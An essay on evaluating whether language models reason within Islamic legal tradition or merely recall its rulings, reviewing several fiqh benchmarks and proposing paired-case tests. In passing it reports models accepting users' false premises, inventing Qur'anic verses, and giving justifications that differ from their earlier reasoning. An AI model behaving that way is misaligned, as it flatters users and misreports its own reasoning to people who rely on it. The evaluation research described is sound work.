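# Testing whether an AI model grasps a tradition's standards of argument or only its past conclusions

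## What is the difference between knowing a tradition's rulings and knowing how it argues?

Religious, legal and ethical traditions build up records of rulings, such as fatwas in Islam, responsa in Judaism and court decisions in the common law. Large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that includes much of this record, and they can often repeat what a tradition's scholars have held. A trained jurist or rabbi can also answer a question nobody has asked before, using methods that colleagues recognise, and defend the answer against their objections. Researchers have begun to ask which of these abilities language models have. This is hard to test because on most questions both abilities lead to the same answer.

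The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), defined a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that make up the tradition. On this view, the rulings are what the argument has produced so far. Members carry on the argument over generations, with shared texts, authorities and ways of settling questions. Their standards of argument are what they count as a relevant reason, a valid inference, a stronger authority or a successful refutation. These standards are easier to miss than the rulings listed in books, because they mostly show up in how members argue.

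### Wine in Islamic law

Every school of Islamic law forbids grape wine (*khamr*) in any quantity. Sheikh and Islam (2018), in *Islam, Alcohol, and Identity*, quote the jurist Ibn Rushd, who recorded agreement on this and on a ban on drinking any liquor to the point of intoxication. He also recorded a disagreement about smaller amounts of other intoxicating drinks. Most jurists of the Hijaz, the region of Mecca and Medina, forbade them in any amount. The jurists of Kufa in Iraq, among them Abū Ḥanīfa (d. 767), whose followers became the Hanafi school, held that the law forbids getting drunk on them but not the drinks themselves.

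A ruling's operative reason, in Arabic the *ʿillah*, is the feature of a case on which the ruling depends. If the operative reason for the ban on wine is its power to intoxicate, a jurist can extend the ban by analogy (*qiyās*) to other drinks that share it, such as date wine, barley beer or mead. But Ibn ʿAbbās, a Companion of the Prophet, is reported to have said that God forbade *khamr* for its own substance. If so, the ban can't be extended by analogy, and only the rule against drunkenness covers the other drinks. Two students who hold these opposing views would agree on every question about grape wine and drunkenness, but one would forbid a single cup of mead and the other would permit it.

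The historical dispute was less tidy than this. Both sides argued mostly from texts, and the majority did not strictly need an analogy, because they had a saying of the Prophet that every intoxicant is *khamr*. The Hanafi jurist al-Ṭaḥāwī (d. 933) did not reject that saying or the many like it, but argued that they were ambiguous. They could forbid every drop of an intoxicating drink, or only the amount that intoxicates. He settled the question by turning to ʿUmar, the second caliph, who had himself passed on the Prophet's words against intoxicants. Yet in several reports ʿUmar drinks strong *nabīdh*, the general name for intoxicating drinks other than *khamr*. In one of them he grimaces at its strength, adds water and drinks again. Al-Ṭaḥāwī reasoned that ʿUmar must have understood the ban to cover only intoxication. Hanafis cited ʿUmar less often on other subjects, and Sheikh and Islam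 think he appears here because the rival schools ranked him as the highest legal authority after the Prophet.

Someone could memorise "a little *nabīdh* is permitted" without knowing that a transmitter's conduct can determine the meaning of what he transmitted, or that an authority the opponent accepts counts for more in a dispute than one he doesn't.

The strength of an argument also affects the ruling. Al-Samarqandī, a twelfth-century Hanafi, prescribed eighty lashes for drinking any *khamr*, and excommunication for anyone who denied the ban, because a categorical text of the Qur'an establishes it. He also forbade a middle group of drinks in any amount, but only as a precaution, since the reports about them conflict. Anyone who denied that ban remained a Muslim, anyone who drank them without getting drunk was not lashed, and al-Samarqandī sided with Abū Ḥanīfa in letting people trade in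 them. A list of forbidden drinks would include both *khamr* and the middle group without showing these differences.

The Hanafi answer later changed, at least in what muftis (jurists who issue fatwas) told the public. Haider, in *Contesting Intoxication* (2013), argues that the school abandoned its position and endorsed complete prohibition, perhaps because of a growing moral stigma, and that it did so by reinterpreting al-Shaybānī (d. 806), a founding figure. Sheikh and Islam argue instead that only the fatwa changed, not the doctrine. A seventeenth-century Indian compendium still lists certain drinks as lawful in small amounts according to most jurists, then adds that "the fatwa in our times" follows al-Shaybānī's stricter opinion, because sinners gather over such drinks to get drunk. The later texts Sheikh and Islam quote make their account of the doctrine more convincing, though a layman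 asking a mufti would have received much the same answer either way. On both accounts, the jurists reached the new answer through an authority the school already recognised.

Jurists had to rule on hashish, which Islam's founding texts do not mention. Islamic Law Blog's *Hashīsh* (2018) recounts that some held that it intoxicates and therefore invalidates the user's prayer, while others held this only of the cooked form. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarāfī classed it instead as a substance that corrupts the mind without intoxicating. He did not condone it, but he concluded that it does not invalidate prayer as liquor does. The jurists disagreed about which operative reason applied, and the answer determined whether a person's prayer was valid.

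Muslim jurists distinguish *taqlīd*, following an earlier authority's ruling without deriving it afresh, from *ijtihād*, the independent reasoning by which a qualified jurist derives a ruling from the sources. Canopy Forum's *Will Abu Hanifa Have a Beer and Smoke Hashish with Me* (2025) gives an example of *ijtihād* in which a scholar extends the Prophet's words about drinks that intoxicate in large amounts to substances that contain no alcohol. Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026), in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, describe ranks of competence from the independent *mujtahid*, who practises *ijtihād*, through the mufti to the *muqallid*, who practises *taqlīd*. *Taqlīd* is a respectable practice that most believers follow, and a model that did it accurately would be useful to many of them. The problem arises when someone asks it a question that past rulings don't cover and it answers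 just as confidently.

### Two hypotheses about a model

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a program gives it passages of text, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Rulings and the arguments for them are both part of this text. Further training, based partly on people's ratings of the model's answers, turns it into an assistant. The model's training cutoff is the date after which developers added no text to the training data.

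A model might answer a tradition's questions by recalling rulings or by applying standards. If it recalls rulings, it has stored the answers along with the phrases that accompany them, and it gives a new question whatever answer went with similar questions. If it applies standards, it has learned from many examples how scholars argue, and it can use that method on facts it has not seen before.

Training by prediction does not rule out the second hypothesis. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. So prediction can produce more than a store of past games. Othello is simpler than a legal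 tradition, though. Its rules are few and every legal move follows them, whereas the record of a legal tradition mixes strong arguments with weak ones and rival schools with each other, and often gives the ruling without the reasoning. Freire and colleagues add that information researchers can find in a model's internal state may not reliably affect what the model does.

The same review retells a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that supports the opposite conclusion. A hyper-intelligent octopus eavesdrops on the messages of two stranded people, learns to predict them and passes for one of the pair until a reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Jurists care a great deal about such circumstances, including whether people are gathering to get drunk. Omran and colleagues base much of their case against models on the argument that a model cannot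 reliably infer intention, custom or the consequences of a ruling. This is a serious objection to using a model as a mufti, but a weaker objection to testing one, because the tester can write the circumstances into the question and see what the model does with them.

The usual instrument for measuring models is a benchmark: a fixed set of questions, a reference answer for each (the answer the test treats as correct) and a rule for scoring. A benchmark made of settled rulings cannot separate the two hypotheses, since both predict the right answer to a question about grape wine. Their predictions part in these places:

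- The tester changes the decisive fact and leaves the rest of the wording alone. The question describes grape juice in a wine jar on a tavern table, but the juice has not fermented. A jurist permits it, and a model that goes by familiar wording will tend to forbid it. Moving the jar from the tavern to a kitchen, on the other hand, should change nothing.
- The tester offers a bad argument for an accepted ruling. "God forbade wine because it is red" arrives at the right place, and a reasoner who goes by conclusions will let it pass. Anyone who understands what an operative reason has to do will ask about pomegranate juice.
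- The tester asks about a departure case, meaning a later ruling that differs from what the most similar earlier rulings would give. The Hanafi fatwas against small amounts of *nabīdh* are departure cases. Centuries of Hanafi texts pointed to permission, so copying the nearest precedent would have given the wrong prediction. A reasoner who knew how muftis respond to widespread abuse had at least a chance of seeing them coming.
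- The tester asks about a new case, one on which the tradition has no recorded ruling that the model could have read. Hashish no longer qualifies, because al-Qarāfī's answer and his opponents' answers are all in print. That is why the training cutoff matters: testers need questions that scholars answered only after it, or have not answered yet.

Real models may well fall between the hypotheses, applying the standards well in a heavily documented field like inheritance and only recalling rulings elsewhere. A model could also fail in a way neither hypothesis describes, by reasoning competently from someone else's standards. Asked about a new sedative, it might argue that the drug damages health and conclude that Muslims may not take it. The argument is decent, and Muslim jurists do give weight to harm, but it skips the question that divided al-Qarāfī and his opponents, which was whether the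 substance intoxicates. It therefore can't help determine whether the prayer of someone who takes the sedative counts.

### The facsimile problem

The same difficulty arises in research on AI and ethics, where Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities called it the facsimile problem (*Nature*, 2026). Freire and colleagues summarise it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas's group distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that "you can perform well but not understand", and that people have begun to credit models with moral expertise because their advice sounds plausible.

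Asking a model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the record contains reasons as well as rulings and a model can reproduce both. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of thirteen models, hypothesises that models pick up the rhetorical conventions of mature moral reasoning in training without the development that normally lies behind them, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, have more direct evidence that stated reasons can mislead. They compared the reasoning that models produced before a verdict on a moral dilemma with the justification the models gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the type of argument differed between the two on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A single language model classified the arguments, so some of the mismatch may be classification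 noise.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that earlier tests failed to draw out what models know. They went back to a benchmark of moral dilemmas that scores answers against a rubric of weighted criteria written by philosophers. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models had earned only 68 to 72 per cent with open-ended answers. When asked to write the rubrics themselves, the models captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. The figures for small models complicate Zhu and Lazar's conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, captured 86 per cent, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended answers earned only 54 per cent. Apparently even a weak model can list the relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar distinguish that knowledge from the ability to organise considerations into a valid answer, which is the ability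 a new case requires.

### Why a test gives evidence and not proof

Passing every test in the list above would not show that a model has the tradition's standards, because a finite set of answers always fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke drew this point from Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His example is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they fit equally well a function Kripke called "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and nothing in the person's past answers shows which function they were following. Kripke went further and doubted that any fact about the person settles the matter, but the problem for testing doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

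The wine rulings fit at least three rules. One forbids even small amounts of anything that intoxicates, and another forbids small amounts only of fermented grape juice. The eleventh-century Hanafi al-Sarakhsī, whom Sheikh and Islam quote at length, supplied material for a third. He argued that a little *khamr* is forbidden because a little leads to more, while other drinks are so harsh that a small amount does not lead to a large one. A jurist who took that as the operative reason would agree with the other two rules about grape wine and with ordinary Hanafis about rough barley beer, but might forbid a sweet, easy-to-drink apple wine that ordinary Hanafis allowed. A question about apple wine could reveal this difference, but questions about grape wine could not.

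So a good test picks cases on which the remaining rival rules disagree, and each correct answer eliminates some of them. The test never eliminates all of them, but this is equally true of an oral examination of a human student. Examiners can assume that a student's memory is limited. A student who answers two hundred varied questions well has probably not memorised two hundred answers, and more likely understands the method. A model may have read every published case along with the commentary, so the same correct answers are weaker evidence about a model than about a student, unless the examiner has good grounds to think the model could not have read the answers.

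## What do existing tests of models on religious law measure?

Several recent tests evaluate language models on questions about Islamic law. The questions and reference answers come mostly from books and fatwa websites that a model could have been trained on, which favours models that memorise well. How much memorisation helps depends on what each question requires.

### What IslamicLegalBench contains

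*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the other tests in trying to measure reasoning as well as recall. A law professor who specialises in Islamic jurisprudence read 38 books, dating from the eighth century to the present and covering seven Sunni and Shi'i schools, and wrote 271 questions with answers. The team turned these into 749 items, kept 31 as worked examples to put in prompts, and tested nine models on the other 718. It sorted those 718 into 13 tasks and three tiers, by how much skill each task would demand of a human student.

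| Tier | What the model must do | Items | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Decide whether a named book discusses a concept | 267 | 98.50% |
| Low | Name a book's school, author or century (three tasks) | 146 | 87.76% to 91.84% |
| Low | Say whether the author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 46.99% |
| Low | Recall a legal maxim or an article of a code | 13 | 61.54% |
| Moderate | List the conditions of a contract or ruling | 34 | 55.88% |
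| Moderate | Distinguish two similar rules | 21 | 57.14% |
| Moderate | Summarise the effect of an article of a code | 57 | 59.65% |
| High | Explain the operative reason for a ruling | 63 | 82.54% |
| High | Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 83.33% |
| High | Compare jurists or schools | 5 | 80.00% |
| High | Match a ruling to a legal maxim | 17 | 88.24% |

Only 97 of the benchmark's items are in its top tier. More than a third of the benchmark is yes-or-no questions about whether a book discusses a concept. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 98 per cent of these right, but only 21 per cent of the questions about authors. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer is nearly always yes, because the questions were written from passages that discuss the concept. If so, a model could score very well on these questions by always answering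 yes.

In 63 of the top-tier items, the model has to explain a ruling's operative reason, typically one that a named book gives. One sample question concerns the invalid sale of "one of two garments" in al-Sarakhsī's *al-Mabsūṭ*. The model has to explain the operative reason and connect it to *munāzaʿah*, or dispute. Presumably the sale is invalid because buyer and seller could quarrel over which garment they meant, so the question already contains most of the answer. The presence of such clues in a question is called leakage.

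Only twelve items call for analogy to new facts. In the sample item, the model applies a rule about selling *mā laysa fī milkih*, what the seller does not own, to someone selling a car he intends to buy next week. As the dispute over wine showed, the hard part of an analogy is deciding which feature of the old case matters. Here too the question names the rule, so the model doesn't have to do that. Selling goods before buying them is also a stock topic in modern Islamic finance, so the case is not very new. The sample item meant to compare schools uses Abū Ḥanīfa and Abū Yūsuf, his pupil and a member of the same school.

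The reference answers depend on the professor's reading. Elmahjub and colleagues did not have a second person extract answers independently, reasoning that the professor was taking them straight from authoritative texts, but they say experts validated the answers. OpenAI's o3 compared each final answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct, incorrect or refused. It could see any reasoning the tested model had produced but did not grade it, because the benchmark has no reference reasoning. Two Islamic law experts graded a sample of answers and mostly agreed with o3, which is stronger evidence that the marking was accurate than that the reference answers were correct.

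### What the scores can support

GPT-5 scored highest overall, at 67.65 per cent. The nine models were current in 2025 and newer ones may well do better, so the pattern of scores across tasks matters more than the totals.

The overall score is a plain average of the 13 task scores, so the five questions comparing jurists count for as much as the 267 yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 scored 65.42 per cent without worked examples and 67.65 per cent with them. With the examples, it got two more of the five jurist questions right, which added about three points to its overall score, more than its entire gain. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, as does the finding that worked examples help hardly any model.

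The analogy task also has too few questions to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got ten of the twelve questions right without worked examples and seven with them. A score of ten out of twelve is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 95 per cent.

Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions that contain a false premise, to see whether models would object. They say that six of the nine models accepted the premise more than 40 per cent of the time, but in their results table only five models exceed 40 per cent when given worked examples, and only four without them. With worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86 per cent of the false premises, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted about 8 per cent.

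In 45 of the 51 questions, the false premise is about a book's author, period or school. For example, one question describes the *Badāʾiʿ al-Ṣanāʾiʿ*, a Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one. A model can object only if it knows the book's background, so these questions measure knowledge of books as well as willingness to contradict the user. The other six contain an invented legal condition, such as a requirement that a marriage have four male witnesses, and are closer to what a mufti has to catch. Models that accepted more false premises also did worse overall (a correlation of −0.87), partly because the false-premise questions count towards the overall score.

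### Why models explain reasons better than they list conditions

The best score was 55.88 per cent for listing conditions and 82.54 per cent for explaining operative reasons. Elmahjub and colleagues think the difference arises because models lack the texts. On their account, a model that has to give an exact list invents plausible items where its knowledge is missing, but it can explain a principle in general terms and look competent without knowing the book.

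Alternatively, the models may really handle reasons better than details, as many good lawyers do. A jurist can understand why a sale is void and still have to look up the list of conditions.

Some of the gap between lists and explanations comes from the marking, because the headline percentages include only fully correct answers, and an answer that misses one condition out of six counts as partly correct. Without worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fully correct on 56 per cent of the lists and 78 per cent of the explanations, but wrong on only 15 and 10 per cent. The difference in wrong answers was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 24 per cent of the lists and 6 per cent of the explanations, so the marking can't explain the whole gap.

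Elmahjub and colleagues support their reading with two of Claude's answers about the same book, al-Qudūrī's eleventh-century Hanafi manual. For one, Claude had to list the conditions that Abū Ḥanīfa set for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now and the seller delivers the goods later. The reference answer has six conditions. Claude left out the requirement that the price be a known amount. Two conditions that it did list, that the goods be available and that the contract name the place of delivery, were marked as inventions.

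Both conditions are part of Hanafi law. Al-Marghīnānī's twelfth-century *Hidāya*, which builds on al-Qudūrī's manual, attributes seven conditions to Abū Ḥanīfa, the seventh being that the contract name the place of delivery when the goods are costly to transport. It separately requires that the goods be available from the time of the contract until delivery is due. So Claude's answer was incomplete, but Claude had not made these conditions up. The case shows why a second reader would have been useful, and it weakens the best illustration of the claim that models fabricate, though one case doesn't show that the reference answers are often too narrow.

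The other question was why the law forbids exchanging one debt for another, and Claude correctly gave the reasons in the reference answer, usury (*ribā*) and uncertainty (*gharar*). This success doesn't prove much either, because a few reasons, chiefly usury, uncertainty and the risk of dispute, explain a large share of the rulings on invalid sales and recur in book after book. A model that had only learned to repeat these reasons would do well on such questions, so a useful baseline would be a procedure that gives the same two or three reasons for every void contract. Exact lists vary from book to book, so a model has fewer chances to learn each one. This difference in frequency would produce the same gap in the scores whether or not the models understand the reasons they give.

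A model that understands the reasons behind rulings should answer differently from one that only recalls the rulings when the usual reason no longer applies. For example, a model that understands why uncertainty voids a sale should notice when a change in the facts has removed the uncertainty. The questions about operative reasons mostly ask for reasons already stated in a book, so they can't distinguish between the two kinds of model.

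### Tests of recorded rulings

Other benchmarks are more openly tests of knowledge. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, which tests whether a model can give the ruling of a particular school. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship, in both English and Arabic, with an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. The rulings come from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a modern reference work.

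One question is about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet offered such a prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Abū Ḥanīfa and Mālik held that this was a privilege of the Prophet's, so other Muslims should not do it. Al-Shāfiʿī and Ibn Ḥanbal held that they should, because the reports are authentic and anyone who claims a special privilege has to produce evidence for it. That rule about the burden of proof is a good example of a standard of argument. But in the part of the experiment about declining to answer, the prompts told models to leave out proofs from the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, and a judge model marked answers by how closely they matched the reference. So a model can get the question right by remembering which two schools say yes.

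GPT-4o did best in English, with 46 per cent of its answers fully correct, but only 28 per cent in Arabic. Its English scores ranged from 56 per cent for the Hanafi school to 37 per cent for the Maliki, and Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. A model that recalls rulings would be expected to show this pattern, but a model that had learned each school's methods from text would also learn best the school it had read most about. GPT-4o also wrote the question-and-answer pairs from the encyclopedia's entries, translated them, and marked every model's answers, including its own. Native Arabic speakers reviewed the pairs and human annotators checked a tenth of the marks, but it would have been better to use a judge that was not being tested.

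FiqhQA also tests whether models decline questions they can't answer reliably. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. They gave the models a tenth of the questions with a warning that a wrong answer could have extremely harmful effects and that the model would go to jail. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Google's Gemini then declined 90 per cent of the questions and got 1 per cent wrong, while GPT-4o answered more and made more confident mistakes. On IslamicLegalBench, no model declined more than 4 per cent of the time overall. Knowing one's limits is part of a mufti's competence, but every FiqhQA question has a recorded answer, so a refusal shows at most that the model has low confidence in recalling it. A mufti also needs to recognise when the tradition has no settled answer.

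*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did) and law. The 26 models tested had average accuracies across the three subjects of between 39.8 and 93.8 per cent, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

All 4,000 law questions come from al-Jazīrī's encyclopedia of the four schools. Several OpenAI models extracted 2,163 rulings from it, and GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from those rulings. A professor at al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the questions and approved 207. Before extraction, a filter removed about 40 per cent of the book's sections as commentary, philosophical discussion or cross-references. That was sensible for a test of rulings, but a test of argument would probably have needed some of that material.

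In the law questions, the model might have to pick the Shāfiʿī position on congregational prayer, with other schools' positions among the wrong options, or say whether an action is a pillar of a ritual or merely recommended. About 800 questions require the model to combine facts. For example, it may need to know both an act's legal status and its role in the ritual to determine whether omitting it invalidates a prayer. These questions come closest to testing reasoning, though the model still only has to choose among four answers.

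Another 800 questions each have four correct options, one for each school, and the model's choices show which school it favours when the user hasn't named one. Abdelaal and colleagues rightly say that it would be a mistake to mark a model wrong for following a different valid school. A Maliki who gets Hanbali answers without being told so has a problem, which this test can detect. But the test measures only which school's ruling the model picks, and a model could favour a school's rulings without being able to argue for any of them.

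The hadith questions leave out the main evidence a scholar would use to answer them. Muslim scholars grade a report's reliability largely by examining its *isnād*, the chain of people who passed it on. Abdelaal and colleagues removed the chain from each report so that narrators' names would not reveal which collection it came from. About a thousand questions ask the model to grade a report's authenticity. Without the chain, the model mostly has to remember the grade, as a scholar would. The examples of fabricated reports are lines from Arabic poems, which a model might spot by style alone.

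### Inheritance, where the answer can be calculated

Islamic inheritance law is unusual in fixing most shares as fractions. Bouchekif and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice inheritance problems with six options each in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the problems from fatwas on IslamWeb, and four specialists reviewed the problems.

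If a man leaves a father, a mother, a wife and four daughters, the father's share is 1/6, the mother's is 1/6, the wife's is 1/8 and the daughters' together is 2/3. In 24ths, these shares are 4, 4, 3 and 16, which add up to 27, more than the whole estate. Jurists reduce the shares proportionally, a method called *ʿawl*, by dividing the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, so the wife receives 3/27, or 1/9, instead of 1/8.

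OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4 per cent of the problems correctly and Gemini 2.5 answered 90.6 per cent. GPT-4.5 got 74.0 per cent, and the other four models got less than half. The gap between models was wider on the harder problems, which involved several heirs or several generations. GPT-4.5 fell from 86.8 per cent on the easier half to 61.2 on the harder half, and ALLaM, a small Arabic model, fell from 58.0 to 27.8, while o3 fell only from 94.4 to 92.4. Some of the weaker models cited verses that aren't in the Qur'an when they explained their answers.

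Bouchekif and colleagues presume that the IslamWeb fatwas were in the models' training data, so o3 may have scored well partly because it had read many of the cases. But if the weaker models had read them too, reading the answers was not enough to score well. o3's score also fell only slightly on harder problems, which looks more like calculation than recall, because a model is least likely to have memorised unusual combinations of heirs. A tester could easily check this by inventing families that no fatwa has discussed and computing the right answers with existing programs for calculating inheritance shares.

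Such a check would show whether a model can apply rules that are already fixed. Muslim tradition credits the reduction rule to ʿUmar, who faced a new case in which the heirs' shares exceeded the estate, and reports that Ibn ʿAbbās later rejected it. A model can carry out the reduction perfectly without being able to argue either side of that dispute. Some inheritance questions, such as how a grandfather shares with siblings, are still disputed among the schools and would test argument better than the arithmetic does.

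### Ranks of jurist and kinds of failure

The jurists' own ranks of competence help show what these benchmarks leave out. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* lists six ranks from the Syrian jurist al-Zuḥaylī (d. 2015). The lowest is the follower, who adheres to established positions. Above him, the jurist of fatwa applies his school's rulings, the jurist of preference weighs conflicting views, and the restricted jurist extends the school's logic to matters it has not addressed. The top two ranks are jurists who work independently within a school's method and those who establish one.

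FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU cover what a follower or a jurist of fatwa has to know. None of the benchmarks requires a model to weigh conflicting views by the strength of their evidence, as a jurist of preference does. IslamicLegalBench's twelve analogy questions touch on the restricted jurist's work, but they usually supply the rule, if the sample is typical.

Omran and colleagues judge that models far exceed a follower at finding and recalling opinions, partly reproduce a theorist's analysis, and fall short as muftis and as jurists who choose between views. They argue that models cannot rank evidence because they treat memorised texts as equally plausible unless prompted otherwise. This may be right, but the paper reports no tests of its own. It also cites IslamicLegalBench as evidence that models are weak at identifying operative reasons, but the best model explained 83 per cent of them correctly,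 and most models did better on that task than on the benchmark's middle tier. These scores don't show weakness, though the questions may be too easy for them to show competence.

*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, takes a more useful approach to the same gap. It sorts failures into six categories, each pairing a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known type of machine-learning failure, and proposes criteria for evaluating them. The concepts include chains of transmission and the distinction between certain and merely probable evidence. Al-Samarqandī treated *khamr* differently from the middle group of drinks because of that distinction, and questions about such differences would show whether a model can identify how strongly a ruling is established.

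All of these tests concern Islamic law, so their scores don't show how well a model handles Jewish, Catholic, Buddhist, Hindu or Confucian law and ethics. Some of their design might transfer. Ashkenazi and Sephardi authorities often rule differently on the same question, so a version of FiqhQA for Jewish law would make sense. In Catholic moral teaching, a central authority can settle a question for the whole church, so a test would have to separate arguments that were sound before the decision from those that remain open after it.

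### Which of these tests could a good memory pass?

A model that remembered every relevant book word for word but could not construct an argument would get nearly everything right on FiqhQA and most of IslamicMMLU, though it might miss some of the questions that combine facts. On IslamicLegalBench it could fail all twelve analogy questions and still score 92 per cent, far above GPT-5's 68 per cent, because analogy is only one of 13 equally weighted tasks. A low score doesn't prove poor reasoning either, since a brilliant jurist who had never read the 38 books the benchmark draws on would lose marks on authors, centuries and page references.

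Of the four tests, only the inheritance test might require more than memory of past rulings, and only if its cases involve combinations of heirs that the fatwas don't cover. Even a model that remembered every fatwa perfectly would then have to work out the shares from the rules.

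## Does a model's ruling change when the decisive fact changes?

A paired-case test changes a case's decisive fact and, separately, an irrelevant one. In a case about a jar of wine in a tavern, for example, one version might replace the wine with unfermented grape juice and another might move the jar to a kitchen. Only the first change should alter the ruling. The test can use cases the model has certainly read, because a model that only recalls the old ruling will tend to repeat it even when the facts no longer support it.

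### How a paired-case test works

In Hanafi law, a fisherman can't sell a fish he hasn't caught. Al-Marghīnānī explains in the *Hidāya* that the sale is void because the fisherman would be selling something he doesn't own. A tester could write two altered versions of this case. In one, the fisherman has already caught the fish and has it in a bucket beside him. He owns it and can hand it over, so the sale is valid. In the other, the uncaught fish is in a lake instead of a river, and the sale is still void.

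Before any model sees the cases, people trained in the tradition should agree on which fact is decisive and on the ruling for each altered version. The two edits should be about equally long, because otherwise the amount of new wording might explain a difference in the results. The tester gives the model each version in a separate conversation so that it can't compare them. The tester also asks each question several times, since most models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently, and then counts how often the ruling changes in each condition.

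Suppose a tester asks two models whether each of 100 sales is valid or void, and both get 90 right. A benchmark of settled cases would rank the models equally. The tester then alters the 90 cases each model got right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original cases right, of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Ruling flips when the decisive fact changes, of 90 | 81 (90%) | 27 (30%) |
| Ruling flips when an irrelevant fact changes, of 90 | 4 (4%) | 22 (24%) |

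Model A's rulings change with the decisive fact. Model B changes its ruling only five more times when a decisive fact changes than when an irrelevant one does. Chance could easily produce that gap, so Model B probably got its 90 original cases right by recalling them.

The test needs both decisive and irrelevant changes. A model that changed its ruling whenever a case looked unfamiliar might do so after 80 of 90 decisive changes, almost as often as model A, and only the irrelevant changes would reveal the problem. It also helps to ask the original question twice in identical wording. If a model contradicts itself 5 per cent of the time on these repeats, a 5 per cent flip rate after a change in the facts is not evidence that the change affected its ruling.

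The altered case may be in the training data too. Jurists have long taught with pairs like these, and Islamic law has a genre, *furūq* or "distinctions", about matters that look alike but receive different rulings. Al-Qarāfī, who wrote on hashish, also wrote one of the genre's best-known works. The *Hidāya* covers caught fish. So the tester needs alterations that the books don't contain, and these are harder to find for more famous cases.

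Haas's group, which named the facsimile problem, wants tests of moral competence to use the same contrast between relevant and irrelevant changes. As UAB Reporter describes the proposal, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers would vary many such details in each question. If a model responded to the relevant ones, that would be some confirmation of its competence.

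The group also proposes adversarial questions, which are new to the models and designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Presumably few texts discuss such a family, so a model has little to copy. Haas and her co-authors also want testers to vary the format, because in one case models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

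Finally, they suggest a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. Paired cases for a religious tradition depend on such work, because the tradition's own scholars have to supply the list of relevant facts. Whether the fish has scales doesn't affect the Hanafi sale, but it helps determine whether the fish is kosher under Jewish law.

### Judges and models respond to different facts

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already run an experiment with this structure on human judges. In their study, published in 2016, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and, separately, whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Under the law's official standards, only the first of these is relevant to the appeal.

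In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same case that judges and law students had decided in an experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while the law students behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of prompt to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

In a sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, they compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger injured in a car accident while a friend was giving them a lift. The court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, Posner and Saran varied the place of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule, which ties the outcome to a definite fact, or a standard, which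 leaves more to the court's judgment. GPT-5 got every case right. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, as Posner told the audience of an April 2026 lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

On a paired-case test, the models did better than the judges. Each experiment used a single story, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do on a different one. But a model that repeated the outcome of the most similar case it had read would have had trouble following precedent in one version and departing from the lower court in the other.

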